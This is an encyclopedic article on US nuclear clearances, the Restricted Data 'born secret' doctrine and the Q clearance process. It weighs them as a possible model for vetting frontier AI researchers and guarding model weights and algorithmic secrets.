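# Nuclear security clearances and Restricted Data as a model for vetting AI researchers

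## Clearances, classification and why they are proposed for AI

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Since Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the United States has guarded nuclear weapons knowledge with both clearances and an unusually strict rule about the information itself. Researchers and investors have since argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence should be treated the same way, with a government investigation required for people who know how to build the most capable systems and a law making what they know secret. In December 2026, journalists reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US code-breaking, was weighing clearances for one branch of AI research.

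### Secrets and the people who may see them

An official classifies a document, measurement or design by deciding that its release would damage national security and marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. Most information is therefore open until an official classifies it. Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, is instead classified from the moment it is created, whoever creates it, as Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains.

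Clearance determines which people may see restricted information. Investigators look into an applicant's record, finances and foreign ties, and officials then weigh the findings and grant or refuse access, a step called adjudication. Clearance and classification normally go together, but either can exist without the other, and proposals for AI often ask for one without settling the other. A company can vet its staff although nothing they handle is classified, and if a government classifies a technique that thousands of uncleared people already know, it creates legal problems and protects very little.

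A person with a clearance may read a secret at that level only if their job requires it, a rule known as need to know. Compartmentalization extends this idea to a whole project by dividing the work so that few people see all of it. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, relied on both. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers and administrators, and that the FBI ran background checks on them. A construction worker who passed the check still had no need to know the bomb's dimensions. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the weapon, the project kept working groups apart and forbade staff to discuss their work with anyone, including family, except their closest colleagues.

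These rules are meant to protect against insiders, people with authorized access who could steal, leak or sabotage. Fences and passwords don't stop someone who is allowed past them. Vetting tries to keep such people out, and compartmentalization limits what they can take if vetting fails. Vetting did not stop Edward Snowden, who held a clearance when he copied and leaked NSA documents in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that it "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats", and the NSA began to require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks.

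### What an AI company has to protect

The most obvious target is the finished model. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the product of the training without paying for it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top openly released models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few.

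Ordinary security measures can help protect model weights. A company can keep the file on isolated machines, limit how fast data leave the building and monitor the few people with access to it. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct read access to the full weights of a frontier model. Strict rules could therefore apply only to small groups. Releasing a model to customers is harder to manage, because outsiders can train a smaller model to imitate its answers and so recover part of what the weights contain.

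Algorithmic insights are techniques or design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, and people carry much of this knowledge in their heads. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for guarding it in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He compared AI laboratories to quantitative trading firms, where insiders had told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough information to wipe out the firm's advantage. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, so a few years of stolen secrets would be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power to the thief. He counted thousands of people with access to the most important secrets across the laboratories of 2024, and guessed that only dozens truly needed the implementation details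 of any one breakthrough. He thought the companies could apply the need-to-know rule but were not doing so.

Others share the worry but not the optimism about fixing the problem. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher judged that the theft of algorithmic secrets was probably more neglected than the theft of weights. Scher pointed out the underlying difficulty in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026): these secrets are often small pieces of knowledge.

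Weapons knowledge poses the same problems. A physicist who has worked out how to compress a ball of plutonium evenly still knows it at home and after leaving the job, and can pass it on in conversation. Model weights are more like the bombs themselves, and Aschenbrenner likened their theft to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb at Los Alamos. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict AI research, draws a similar distinction: if chips are the fissile material, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science."

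Someone who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the industrial plant to produce it. Mark and Scher themselves observe that physicists had discovered and published the basic science in the decades before the war, and that a weapon also required infrastructure. Because of this second barrier, a leak did not by itself produce a new nuclear power. Whether AI secrecy has a comparable barrier behind it depends on how long powerful AI continues to need enormous numbers of chips.

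### If computing power stops being scarce

For now, most proposals to control AI start with hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that computing power mainly determines what an AI system can do and accounts for the vast majority of the leading companies' spending. Chips are also physical objects that governments can count. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make virtually all of the high-end ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. By comparison, investigating researchers' private lives looks intrusive and unreliable.

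The number of chips needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, which makes AI harder to control through computing power. Published estimates collected by Barnett range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of r each year, a training run that needs C chips today would need C/rᵗ chips after t years. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would fit on 100 chips, a few racks of machines, in a little over six years at the slow rate and in under two at the fast rate. This assumes that the trend holds and that the run lasts equally long, and the wide range of estimates shows how hard the trend is to measure. Even six years is short by the standards of arms control. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development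 of superintelligence. Barnett concludes that control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes a more abrupt version of the same fear, which was common in discussions of AI risk ten or twenty years ago. In this scenario, known as "brain in a box in a basement", a small team with very little computing power finds the right method, and its system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. An export ban on chips would then stop hardly anyone. The only scarce input left would be the people who knew the method, so a government that wanted any control would have to exercise it over them.

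The evidence is mixed on how close AI research is to no longer needing large-scale computing. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half had needed less computing power than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia data-center chip. Scher describes a cluster of that size as more than an average consumer owns but "effectively undetectable", so much of the inventing can already happen out of sight. Testing is harder to do at that size. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research finding that several of the most consequential advances deliver different benefits at different scales. A small hidden group could therefore produce many ideas but have trouble telling which were good.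 This makes the argument for controlling expertise partly about the present, but mostly about a future in which large-scale tests are no longer needed.

The number of people involved is small enough to make control conceivable. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting the technical staff of the frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and chip company employee. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable, which is fewer people than the Manhattan Project employed. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of such researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and adds that a state would find it hard to recruit top scientists into a secret program unnoticed.

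Aschenbrenner and MIRI would use this control for different purposes, and a law written for one would serve the other badly. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to keep working at nearly full speed while China learned nothing. Clearances suit that aim because they let approved people carry on. The MIRI proposal would let governments stop the most dangerous research altogether, but a clearance does not stop its holder from doing that research. Here the nuclear precedent is useful mainly for keeping existing knowledge from spreading while a ban is in force.

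Both aims are limited by the knowledge that has already spread. Until a couple of years before Aschenbrenner wrote, AI companies published nearly everything, including the basic design of today's language models, and no clearance system can make that secret again. Both aims also depend on humans continuing to do the research. In June 2026 Scher still described human researchers as important but expected that to change substantially within several years. He argues that once AI systems can do the work, a covert project needs only computing power. Vetting people would then be much less useful, and the things to guard would be the weights of models that can do research and the chips to run them.

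### Early arguments over the nuclear comparison

Aschenbrenner's essay, released on June 4, 2024, made the comparison most forcefully. *Lock Down the Labs* called for "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances", constant monitoring, reduced freedom to leave, rigid separation of information, and research done entirely inside the sealed rooms the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Aschenbrenner thought only the government could do this, because only it can investigate people so deeply or threaten them with prison for leaking.

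His historical example was graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper before agreeing. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same measurement early in 1941 but got the wrong result and had no American figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner writes that this choice "ultimately doomed" the German effort. The official history of classification that Mark and Scher quote is more careful, and says only that the German program might have been significantly different. Either way, the episode is better evidence for withholding results than for vetting people, because Fermi kept his result secret at a colleague's urging, and nobody had investigated his background or threatened him with prison.

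Some objections were practical. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the essay's forecast of imminent human-level AI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Without that forecast, the case for emergency measures is weaker. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The same article cites a count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers were originally from China, which could make background checks slow or impossible for a large share of the people a secure project would want. Aschenbrenner answered the complaint about friction by arguing that a country that keeps 90 percent of its research speed and all of its secrets is better off than one that works at full speed and loses everything, but he did not show that the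 loss of speed would be as small as 10 percent.

The best-known attack came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On a July 2024 podcast, reported in Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), he described warning Biden administration officials that regulating AI as a technology could amount to banning kinds of mathematics. He said they replied, in words he called "verbatim", that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that this research had vanished, and that it could do the same again: "we will classify any area of math" that seemed to lead in a bad direction. He discussed his break with the administration again that December in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. His partner Ben Horowitz gave a milder version, without the vow to end lines of research,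 in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). In his account, a single official answers that restricting mathematics is possible, that the government did as much for nuclear physics in the 1940s, and that some of the material is still classified.

Both accounts come from one firm with large investments in AI startups. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) cautioned that it was unknown how others present would recall the discussions, and noted that the administration's public measures were less drastic. These accounts are decent evidence that somebody in the White House had the nuclear precedent in mind, though poor evidence of a plan to use it. Andreessen nevertheless agreed with Aschenbrenner that security at American AI laboratories was poor. *Lock Down the Labs* quotes him comparing it to Swiss cheese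 and saying he assumes that China downloads the laboratories' research every night.

Horowitz also told The Innermost Loop that nuclear secrecy failed because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway, down to the trigger mechanism. Mark and Scher read the record more favorably, noting that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group having one. Neither reading isolates the effect of secrecy, because the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium also held back would-be bomb makers. Horowitz speculated that classification may have slowed fundamental physics too, but said he did not know what remained secret.

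Mark and Scher favor classifying some AI research but expect a serious obstacle in the courts. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, so an order forbidding publication would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. To keep one in force, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

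## The Atomic Energy Act and Restricted Data

No court has definitively ruled on whether the First Amendment allows Congress to restrict what private citizens may disclose about nuclear weapons. The restriction depends on the category of Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept with small changes when it replaced the Act in 1954. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory history, calls the two Acts the only American statutes to have set up a program to restrict the spread of information. Officials classify most other government secrets under a president's executive order.

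### From voluntary censorship to section 10

Physicists began censoring themselves before the government asked them to. American scientists held back several results, including Fermi's on graphite, and in June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a procedure for reviewing fission papers before journals printed them. A few researchers received sensitive papers immediately, and journals would publish them later under their original dates so that the authors kept credit. The civilian committee of university and industry leaders that ran early defense research also introduced compartmentalization, Quist argues, to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. He thinks these wartime habits made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists.

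When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, he said the government did not intend to reveal how it had made the bomb while it looked for ways to protect the world from sudden destruction. In the same statement, which *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* quotes, he promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill on December 20, 1945. His first draft left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information", but legislators had trouble separating the two. Congress was already worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic work when news broke early in 1946 of Soviet spying on that work in the United States and Canada. The final Act, which became law on August 1, 1946, covered nearly all information about atomic energy, partly because of the fear of spies and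 partly because legislators had failed to write a narrower definition.

Section 10 of the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members, to control Restricted Data to protect "the common defense and security" while encouraging the spread of scientific information. Anyone who passed on the data with intent to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. Anyone who passed it on without that intent, but with reason to believe it would harm the country or help a foreign one, faced up to ten years in prison.

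The same section introduced vetting through the Commission's contracts. Contractors, licensees and Commission-funded researchers had to agree in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the FBI had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had decided that access would not endanger the country. People whom the Manhattan Project had already admitted could keep their access while they were being investigated. Section 145 of the 1954 Act continues the vetting requirement.

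### All data, minus what officials release

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects, one of which is the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons. Congress added the word "design" in 1954. The Act defines it to include drawings and specifications, the information they contain, and the research data behind them (text reprinted by CustomsMobile).

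The materials part of the Restricted Data definition covers the production of special nuclear material. A related provision, *50 USC 47f*, defines that term as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material the government adds under the 1954 Act. Restricted Data therefore includes methods of enriching uranium and making plutonium. The energy part covers the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, including in reactors that generate electricity. The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category under section 142.

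Under an executive order, information becomes classified only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is the exception because, on the "born secret" reading, it includes all information in the Act's three subjects until officials remove it. In Quist's strict version of this reading, the government has no power to decide that information is Restricted Data, only the power to declassify it. The Act doesn't call the data "classified", but Quist infers the term from the provisions on declassification.

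McMahon presented the fixed definition as a protection for citizens. The Commission could remove information from the category but could not add to it, so officials could not expand what counted as a crime. That protection depended on a clear definition, but a 1950 article in Physics Today pointed out that nobody could define the secret area accurately without revealing some of its contents. Scientists in those years feared that publishing ordinary findings might break the law.

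The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) asserts the department's authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, but the department's working rules are milder than a strict reading of the Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is only presumed secret until the department's Director of Classification makes an initial determination. To keep it secret, the Director must also conclude that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt. Quist, commenting on an earlier version of the doubt rule, questioned whether the Act allows this discretion, since on his reading Congress has already classified the information. The department has also let researchers work openly on most new methods of separating isotopes until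 a method shows reasonable potential for producing practical quantities.

### Restricted Data beside ordinary classification

| | Restricted Data | Information classified by executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the secret | Anyone whose work falls within the definition | An official with authority to classify |
| Government ownership or control | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| How secrecy ends | An official declassifies the information; there is no expiry date | A set date or event arrives, or an official declassifies it sooner |
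| Who may see it | People with a Q or L clearance and a need to know, plus approved defense personnel | People with a clearance at the right level and a need to know |
| Penalties | Sections 224 to 227 of the Act | The Espionage Act and other separate statutes |

An official who classifies a military plan under an executive order must say how long it will stay secret. But regulations forbid automatic declassification of Restricted Data, so a bomb drawing from 1950 remains secret until someone with authority reviews and declassifies it.

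Section 143 of the Act, as codified, lets defense agencies approve their own staff, contractors and service members for access to Restricted Data. The Secretary of Defense must find that the agency's vetting is in "reasonable conformity" with the nuclear standards, and the person's duties must require the data.

The Act's heaviest penalties depend on intent. Under section 224, a person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A person who lacks that intent but has reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years. Section 225 allows a life sentence for acquiring the data with harmful intent, and section 226 does the same for concealing, altering or destroying records from government-backed nuclear work. Congress removed the death penalty from all three sections in 1969.

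Section 227 requires no harmful intent, but its main offense applies only to insiders: current and former government staff, service members, contractors, licensees and their employees. An insider who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorized person faces a fine of at most $12,500 under this section and no prison term. Such a small penalty for information that Congress guarded so closely suggests that losing a clearance, and with it a career, deters insiders more than section 227 does. Ordinary classified information has no comparable set of offenses because it is classified under an executive order, which cannot create a crime. Prosecutors rely mainly on the Espionage Act, which protects information relating to national defense whether or not it is classified.

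### Declassification and Formerly Restricted Data

Section 142 allows the Department of Energy, as the Commission's successor, to declassify data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter, since it allowed publication only if the Commission found no adverse effect on defense. Congress also ordered a continuous review in 1954. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, the department must now re-examine its classification guides (reviewers' written instructions on which facts are secret) at least once every five years.

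*Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists subjects that reviewers should presume secret or open. The initials stand for Restricted Data and two categories derived from it. Subjects presumed secret include detailed weapon designs, weaknesses in American weapons and the critical steps in making nuclear material. Those presumed open include mathematics and physics, civilian power reactors apart from uranium enrichment, and the time, place and approximate yield of American nuclear tests. Officials then consider how widely known a fact already is, whether it would help a state or terrorists build a weapon, and what the public would gain from its release.

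Leaked information stays classified. If people with access find a nuclear secret in a magazine, they are not allowed to confirm it or correct its errors, because other readers could learn from their comments which parts to trust.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. Section 142 lets the Department of Energy and the Defense Department jointly remove information from Restricted Data if it mainly concerns the military use of weapons and the armed forces can protect it adequately. Examples include weapon yields and storage locations. Officers who plan for the use of a bomb need such facts but seldom need to know how to build one, and they can receive them on an ordinary military clearance. Sharing the information with a foreign government still requires a formal agreement. Since 2013 the two departments have been able to move design information back into Restricted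 Data. A parallel arrangement with the Director of National Intelligence covers information about foreign nuclear programs. Quist takes this as a sign that even a foreign government's nuclear data counts as Restricted Data under the Act.

Full declassification was much harder to undo. According to Quist, officials long understood the Act to mean that they could not reclassify data once they had released it. Between 1955 and 1978 they released a great deal, largely to promote nuclear power, and some of it helped other countries toward weapons more than officials had expected. India's 1974 nuclear test added to the concern. In 1981 Congress responded by allowing the Department of Energy to restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including weapons data it had already declassified. Rules from 1998 also let the department classify new findings in a field it had previously opened, unless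 those findings had already spread widely.

### Letting companies into reactor work

Before 1954, a private company could usually see Restricted Data only if it was doing defense work. The Commission made an exception in 1951, when it began letting industrial study teams examine the prospects for reactors. There were eighteen teams by December 1954. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower promised to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The 1954 Act encouraged commercial reactors, but Congress did not expressly provide for giving companies the secret data they would need to build them.

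The Commission solved this problem administratively. On April 20, 1955, it established the Access Permit Program, which let a permit holder obtain Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy "for use in his business, trade or profession". A company no longer needed a defense contract to show a need to know. The Commission also created the L clearance for people who needed only Confidential atomic information, and kept the Q clearance for full access. An engineer designing a power plant could work with the less sensitive data without qualifying to see weapon designs.

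These arrangements rest on regulations that may now need periodic renewal. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) attached expiry dates to many of its rules, effective July 13, 2026 unless significant objections led the department to withdraw the change. PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years* lists the rules on access permits and classification among those set to expire after five years. If the classification rules lapsed, the statutory definition of Restricted Data would remain in force without the exceptions and presumptions that make it more workable.

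### A weapon design written at home

On the born secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a physicist who works out a new bomb design using only published physics creates Restricted Data as she writes it down, even if she has never worked for the government, held a clearance or signed a nuclear contract. The published physics is probably open, since basic science is on the list of subjects presumed unclassified. But her design is data concerning the design of an atomic weapon, and no official can have declassified it because no official has seen it.

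She has committed no crime by writing it. Quist notes that the Act does not forbid people to generate Restricted Data, only to communicate it to anyone without authorization. Building the device would violate the separate ban on atomic weapons, which carries a minimum of 25 years in prison under the U.S. Code. She may have to report her invention to the government. The 1946 Act gave inventors sixty days to do so, and the current Act retains a reporting duty.

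Her right to keep the notebook is less clear. Quist observes that a person could create Restricted Data and then lose the right to possess it because they lack a clearance or a need to know. But none of the offenses in sections 224 to 227 covers keeping one's own notes without harmful intent. If she asks a friend at Los Alamos whether the design would work, the friend is not allowed to tell her.

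Under current regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data. Neither may delegate the decision, which must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. The Secretary first used this power in June 2001, on a laser process for separating isotopes, and Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) described that case as the most recent. Before such a determination, the statute appears to make the contents of a private researcher's notebook secret already, while the regulation treats their secrecy as something a senior official has yet to decide.

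Suppose she posts the design online. If prosecutors can show that she had reason to believe someone would use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, she faces up to ten years in prison under section 224, and up to life if she intended that result. After posting a working bomb design publicly, she would find it hard to deny that she had reason to believe this. The case is much weaker if she shows it privately to a trusted colleague. The main offense in section 227 does not apply to her because she isn't an insider. However, the section's separate conspiracy clause begins with a new "whoever", so it might cover two outsiders who agreed to share data they knew to be restricted.

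The government could also seek an injunction under the 1954 Act to stop her from publishing. It has taken a private party to court over Restricted Data only once, when it sued the magazine The Progressive in 1979, and it dropped that case before a final ruling. It therefore remains uncertain whether she may legally publish her own idea.

### Why the category could work

The law was much easier to enforce because few people were ever in her position. In 1946 atomic energy was a subject with recognizable boundaries, although legislators could not separate basic science from technology within them. A reviewer could ask whether a document concerned a bomb, a reactor or the production of a few named materials. An AI version of the definition of Restricted Data would need an equivalent short list.

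Fissionable material was also scarce, and the 1946 Act made the Commission the owner of all of it in the country. Private possession without the Commission's permission was a crime. The Commission could distribute material for research, but never enough to let an applicant build a bomb.

Government ownership of the plants did even more to make vetting practical. The Commission owned every facility that could produce a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time, and private firms ran these plants under contract. Almost anyone with useful knowledge therefore worked for the Commission, its contractors or a project it funded. Employers who wanted a contract had to accept FBI investigations, so officials could vet nearly the whole field without claiming a general power to investigate physicists. *Control of Information*, an early Commission policy paper, stressed that noncritical information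 must reach the public. The Act also barred research contracts from restricting publication beyond what the law already restricted.

These conditions weakened as private industry grew. By 1964 Congress had amended the Act to refer to nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others", in the words of the U.S. Code. When companies or journalists developed nuclear information on their own, the government had no contract to enforce and had to seek their cooperation or go to court. Meanwhile, the Commission and its successors gave up much of the secrecy that was incompatible with a commercial industry. The 1954 definition still covers the use of nuclear material to produce energy, but the department now presumes information about civilian power reactors is open.

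## The Q clearance

A Q clearance lets someone see the most sensitive Restricted Data, including weapon designs. In *How many people have Q Clearance?*, the historian Wellerstein (2021) traces the name to the Manhattan Project's Personnel Security Questionnaire. The Atomic Energy Commission reused the form's initials as labels: P for staff who needed no Restricted Data, S for frequent visitors who might come near it, and Q for people who had to see it. According to figures Wellerstein obtained from the Department of Energy, 92,177 people held Q clearances in April 2021, compared with about 1.25 million who held Top Secret clearances in 2019. Scher's estimate of the number of frontier AI researchers is of the same order of magnitude as the number of Q holders.

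### Who investigates

The 1946 Act immediately gave the FBI a large caseload. Many Manhattan Project workers had left by the time the Commission took over, but those who stayed and needed Restricted Data had to undergo a new investigation. They kept their access while the FBI investigated them. This allowed the plants to keep running, but it also meant that the people who knew the most had access before the new checks were complete.

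In the early 1950s Congress began moving routine checks from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission, then the federal personnel agency. An Act of April 5, 1952 replaced the FBI with the Commission in a statute reprinted by CustomsMobile. Section 145 of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act made the Commission the usual investigator for atomic work.

Under section 145, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, an investigation that raises doubts about someone's loyalty must be referred to the FBI for a full field investigation. Since 1999, the FBI has also had to investigate people in Special Access Programs, which have tighter controls than ordinary classified work. It had to investigate everyone in positions certified as highly sensitive until Congress made those referrals optional in 2003. The statute still names the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the Civil Service Commission's successor,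 as the ordinary investigator, but in practice the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most federal background investigations.

The test has changed less. Section 145 keeps the 1946 wording on "character, associations, and loyalty" and on danger to the common defense and security. A second test came from the general rules for federal employees. *Executive Order 10450* (1953) required "complete and unswerving loyalty" of them and allowed agencies to employ people only if doing so was clearly consistent with national security. The Department of Energy now applies both tests together.

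Congress also wrote some flexibility into section 145. The depth of an investigation should reflect how important the data are, and since 1961 the department has been able to rely on another agency's investigation if that agency cleared the person. In a declared war, officials may give people access to the data before their investigations are finished.

### One applicant's path

An engineer offered a weapons laboratory job that involves Restricted Data can't apply for a Q clearance on her own, because the process starts with an employer who needs her to have one. She must be at least 18 and a US citizen, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*, a guide for applicants and clearance holders. Naturalized citizens qualify, but permanent residency is not enough.

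The laboratory first reviews her background and arranges a drug test, which she must pass within 60 days of signing her security questionnaire, Standard Form 86. After she gives her fingerprints, the site's security office invites her to complete the form. It covers where she has lived, worked and studied, any arrests, her foreign contacts, her finances, and her use of drugs and alcohol.

Investigators compare her answers with employment, criminal and credit records. They interview her at length and talk to her neighbors, colleagues and references. Years spent abroad slow the investigation because foreign records and witnesses are harder to reach. She can refuse to answer a question, but the department may then be unable to make the positive finding it needs, and can stop processing her case.

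The investigators do not decide. They send their findings to the department, whose adjudicators apply guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016 for the whole government. These set out thirteen areas of concern:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behavior
- financial considerations
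- alcohol consumption, drug involvement and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Foreign influence covers relatives, friends or property abroad that another government could use to put pressure on an applicant. Foreign preference covers her own acts, such as serving another country's interests over those of the United States. Personal conduct includes dishonesty, so a false answer on the questionnaire counts against her even if the fact she hid would not have.

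Few of these concerns disqualify an applicant on their own. Bankruptcy is a lawful way to deal with debt, and the department considers each case separately. Therapy does not automatically count against an applicant. Unfiled tax returns and a roommate who uses illegal drugs do raise concerns. The department treats marijuana as an illegal drug even in states that allow it.

The current rules, published in the eCFR as *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016; Title 10, Part 710), call for a "comprehensive, common-sense judgment". If the engineer used drugs as a student, adjudicators should ask how often and how recently, how old she was, whether she has changed, and whether someone could blackmail her over it. Officials will clear her if investigators find nothing unfavorable. If investigators do find something and a doubt remains, officials must resolve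 it "in favor of the national security" by refusing her.

Even with a clearance, she sees only the data her job requires, which may be very little. Commenting on Wellerstein's article, a man who worked for 38 years at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, recalled that virtually everyone at his reactor eventually had a Q clearance. He guessed that 95 percent of them never saw anything classified. The department must now end a clearance within two days of learning that its holder no longer needs it. Checks on her continue for as long as she holds her clearance.

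### Months of waiting

High-risk investigations took an average of 82 days in April to June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of federal vetting. The average falls to 67 days without the slowest tenth of cases, which officials left out of earlier figures. The high-risk group includes Top Secret cases, which require the same level of investigation as a Q clearance, but the figures do not show Q applicants separately.

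The engineer also has to wait for her paperwork and for adjudication. Across the government, the whole process for high-risk positions averaged 148 days in January to March 2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. That was down from 220 days in July to September 2025, but still about twice the official target of 75. Staff of defense contractors wait longer. An initial Top Secret clearance took them 243 days, according to figures that DCSA gave an industry committee and ClearanceJobs reported. The investigation took 97 of those days, and adjudication, which more investigators would not speed up, took 126.

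The improvement may not last. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows DCSA's pending cases rising from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter. It also gives the investigation time as 60 days, while the main report gives 67. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already found significant reliability problems in the data. In a separate assessment, GAO found that agencies had missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process, and that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

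About 80 percent of people who go through federal vetting start work before the final decision, though that figure is based on incomplete data. An agency can make a preliminary determination from a clean questionnaire, fingerprints and quick record checks. For high-risk positions, this took 24 days in spring 2026. The engineer could then begin unclassified work, but section 145 normally bars her from Restricted Data until officials have received the investigators' report and approved her.

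The investigation is fairly cheap. For the year from October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges agencies outside the Defense Department $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, the type a Q clearance requires, or $6,361 for priority service. Inquiries abroad add $990. Private companies that need Q clearances through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, pay about $11,200, because the formula in the NRC's *Appendix A to Part 25* adds 90.2 percent to the DCSA price. But the delay can cost more than the fee. An employer that pays the engineer $150,000 a year spends about $61,000 on her salary over 148 days, and gets little in return unless it has unclassified work for her.

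### If the department has doubts

Suppose investigators find that someone has received large unexplained payments from a relative overseas. The local security office must first try to resolve the matter with that person, usually by asking about the payments. If that fails, the Department of Energy sends the person a letter saying that reliable information has created a "substantial doubt" about their eligibility. The letter must describe the information in as much detail as national security permits.

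She has 20 days to ask for a hearing. If she does not, a senior Department of Energy official decides from the written record. An administrative judge, who is a department lawyer with a Q clearance, conducts the hearing. She can testify, call witnesses and bring a lawyer at her own expense. The department's lawyer must bring out facts both for and against her.

The Department of Energy states in its guide that the engineer must show why she should have the clearance. Unlike a defendant in a criminal trial, who can say nothing and go free if the prosecution fails to prove its case, she has to answer the doubt about her, because a remaining doubt means refusal. The judge may not consider how badly her project would suffer without her.

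Formal rules of evidence do not apply. The judge can consider a disputed statement from someone the applicant cannot question if the head of the agency that supplied it certifies that the source is a confidential intelligence informant and that naming the source would substantially harm the national interest. The applicant receives only a summary of the statement, and the judge must take her disadvantage into account. In such a case, the Secretary of Energy may personally make the final decision to refuse her a clearance.

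Either side can appeal to a panel of three headquarters officials, only one of whom may come from the security field. The panel considers only the existing record, and its decision is final. The deadlines from the letter to the panel's ruling total more than seven months, not counting the time needed to prepare a transcript. The applicant can't enforce them, because the rules give her no rights when a deadline is missed. After a refusal, she must wait at least a year to ask for reconsideration, and she needs a genuine job offer along with either new evidence or convincing proof that she has reformed.

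A person whose eligibility for a Q clearance is in doubt has real protections. They learn the grounds, answer them in person and get a written decision from someone outside the office that raised the doubt. But everyone who decides the case works for the same department as that office, so the courts would be the only independent check. The 1954 hearing that ended J. Robert Oppenheimer's access took place under earlier rules.

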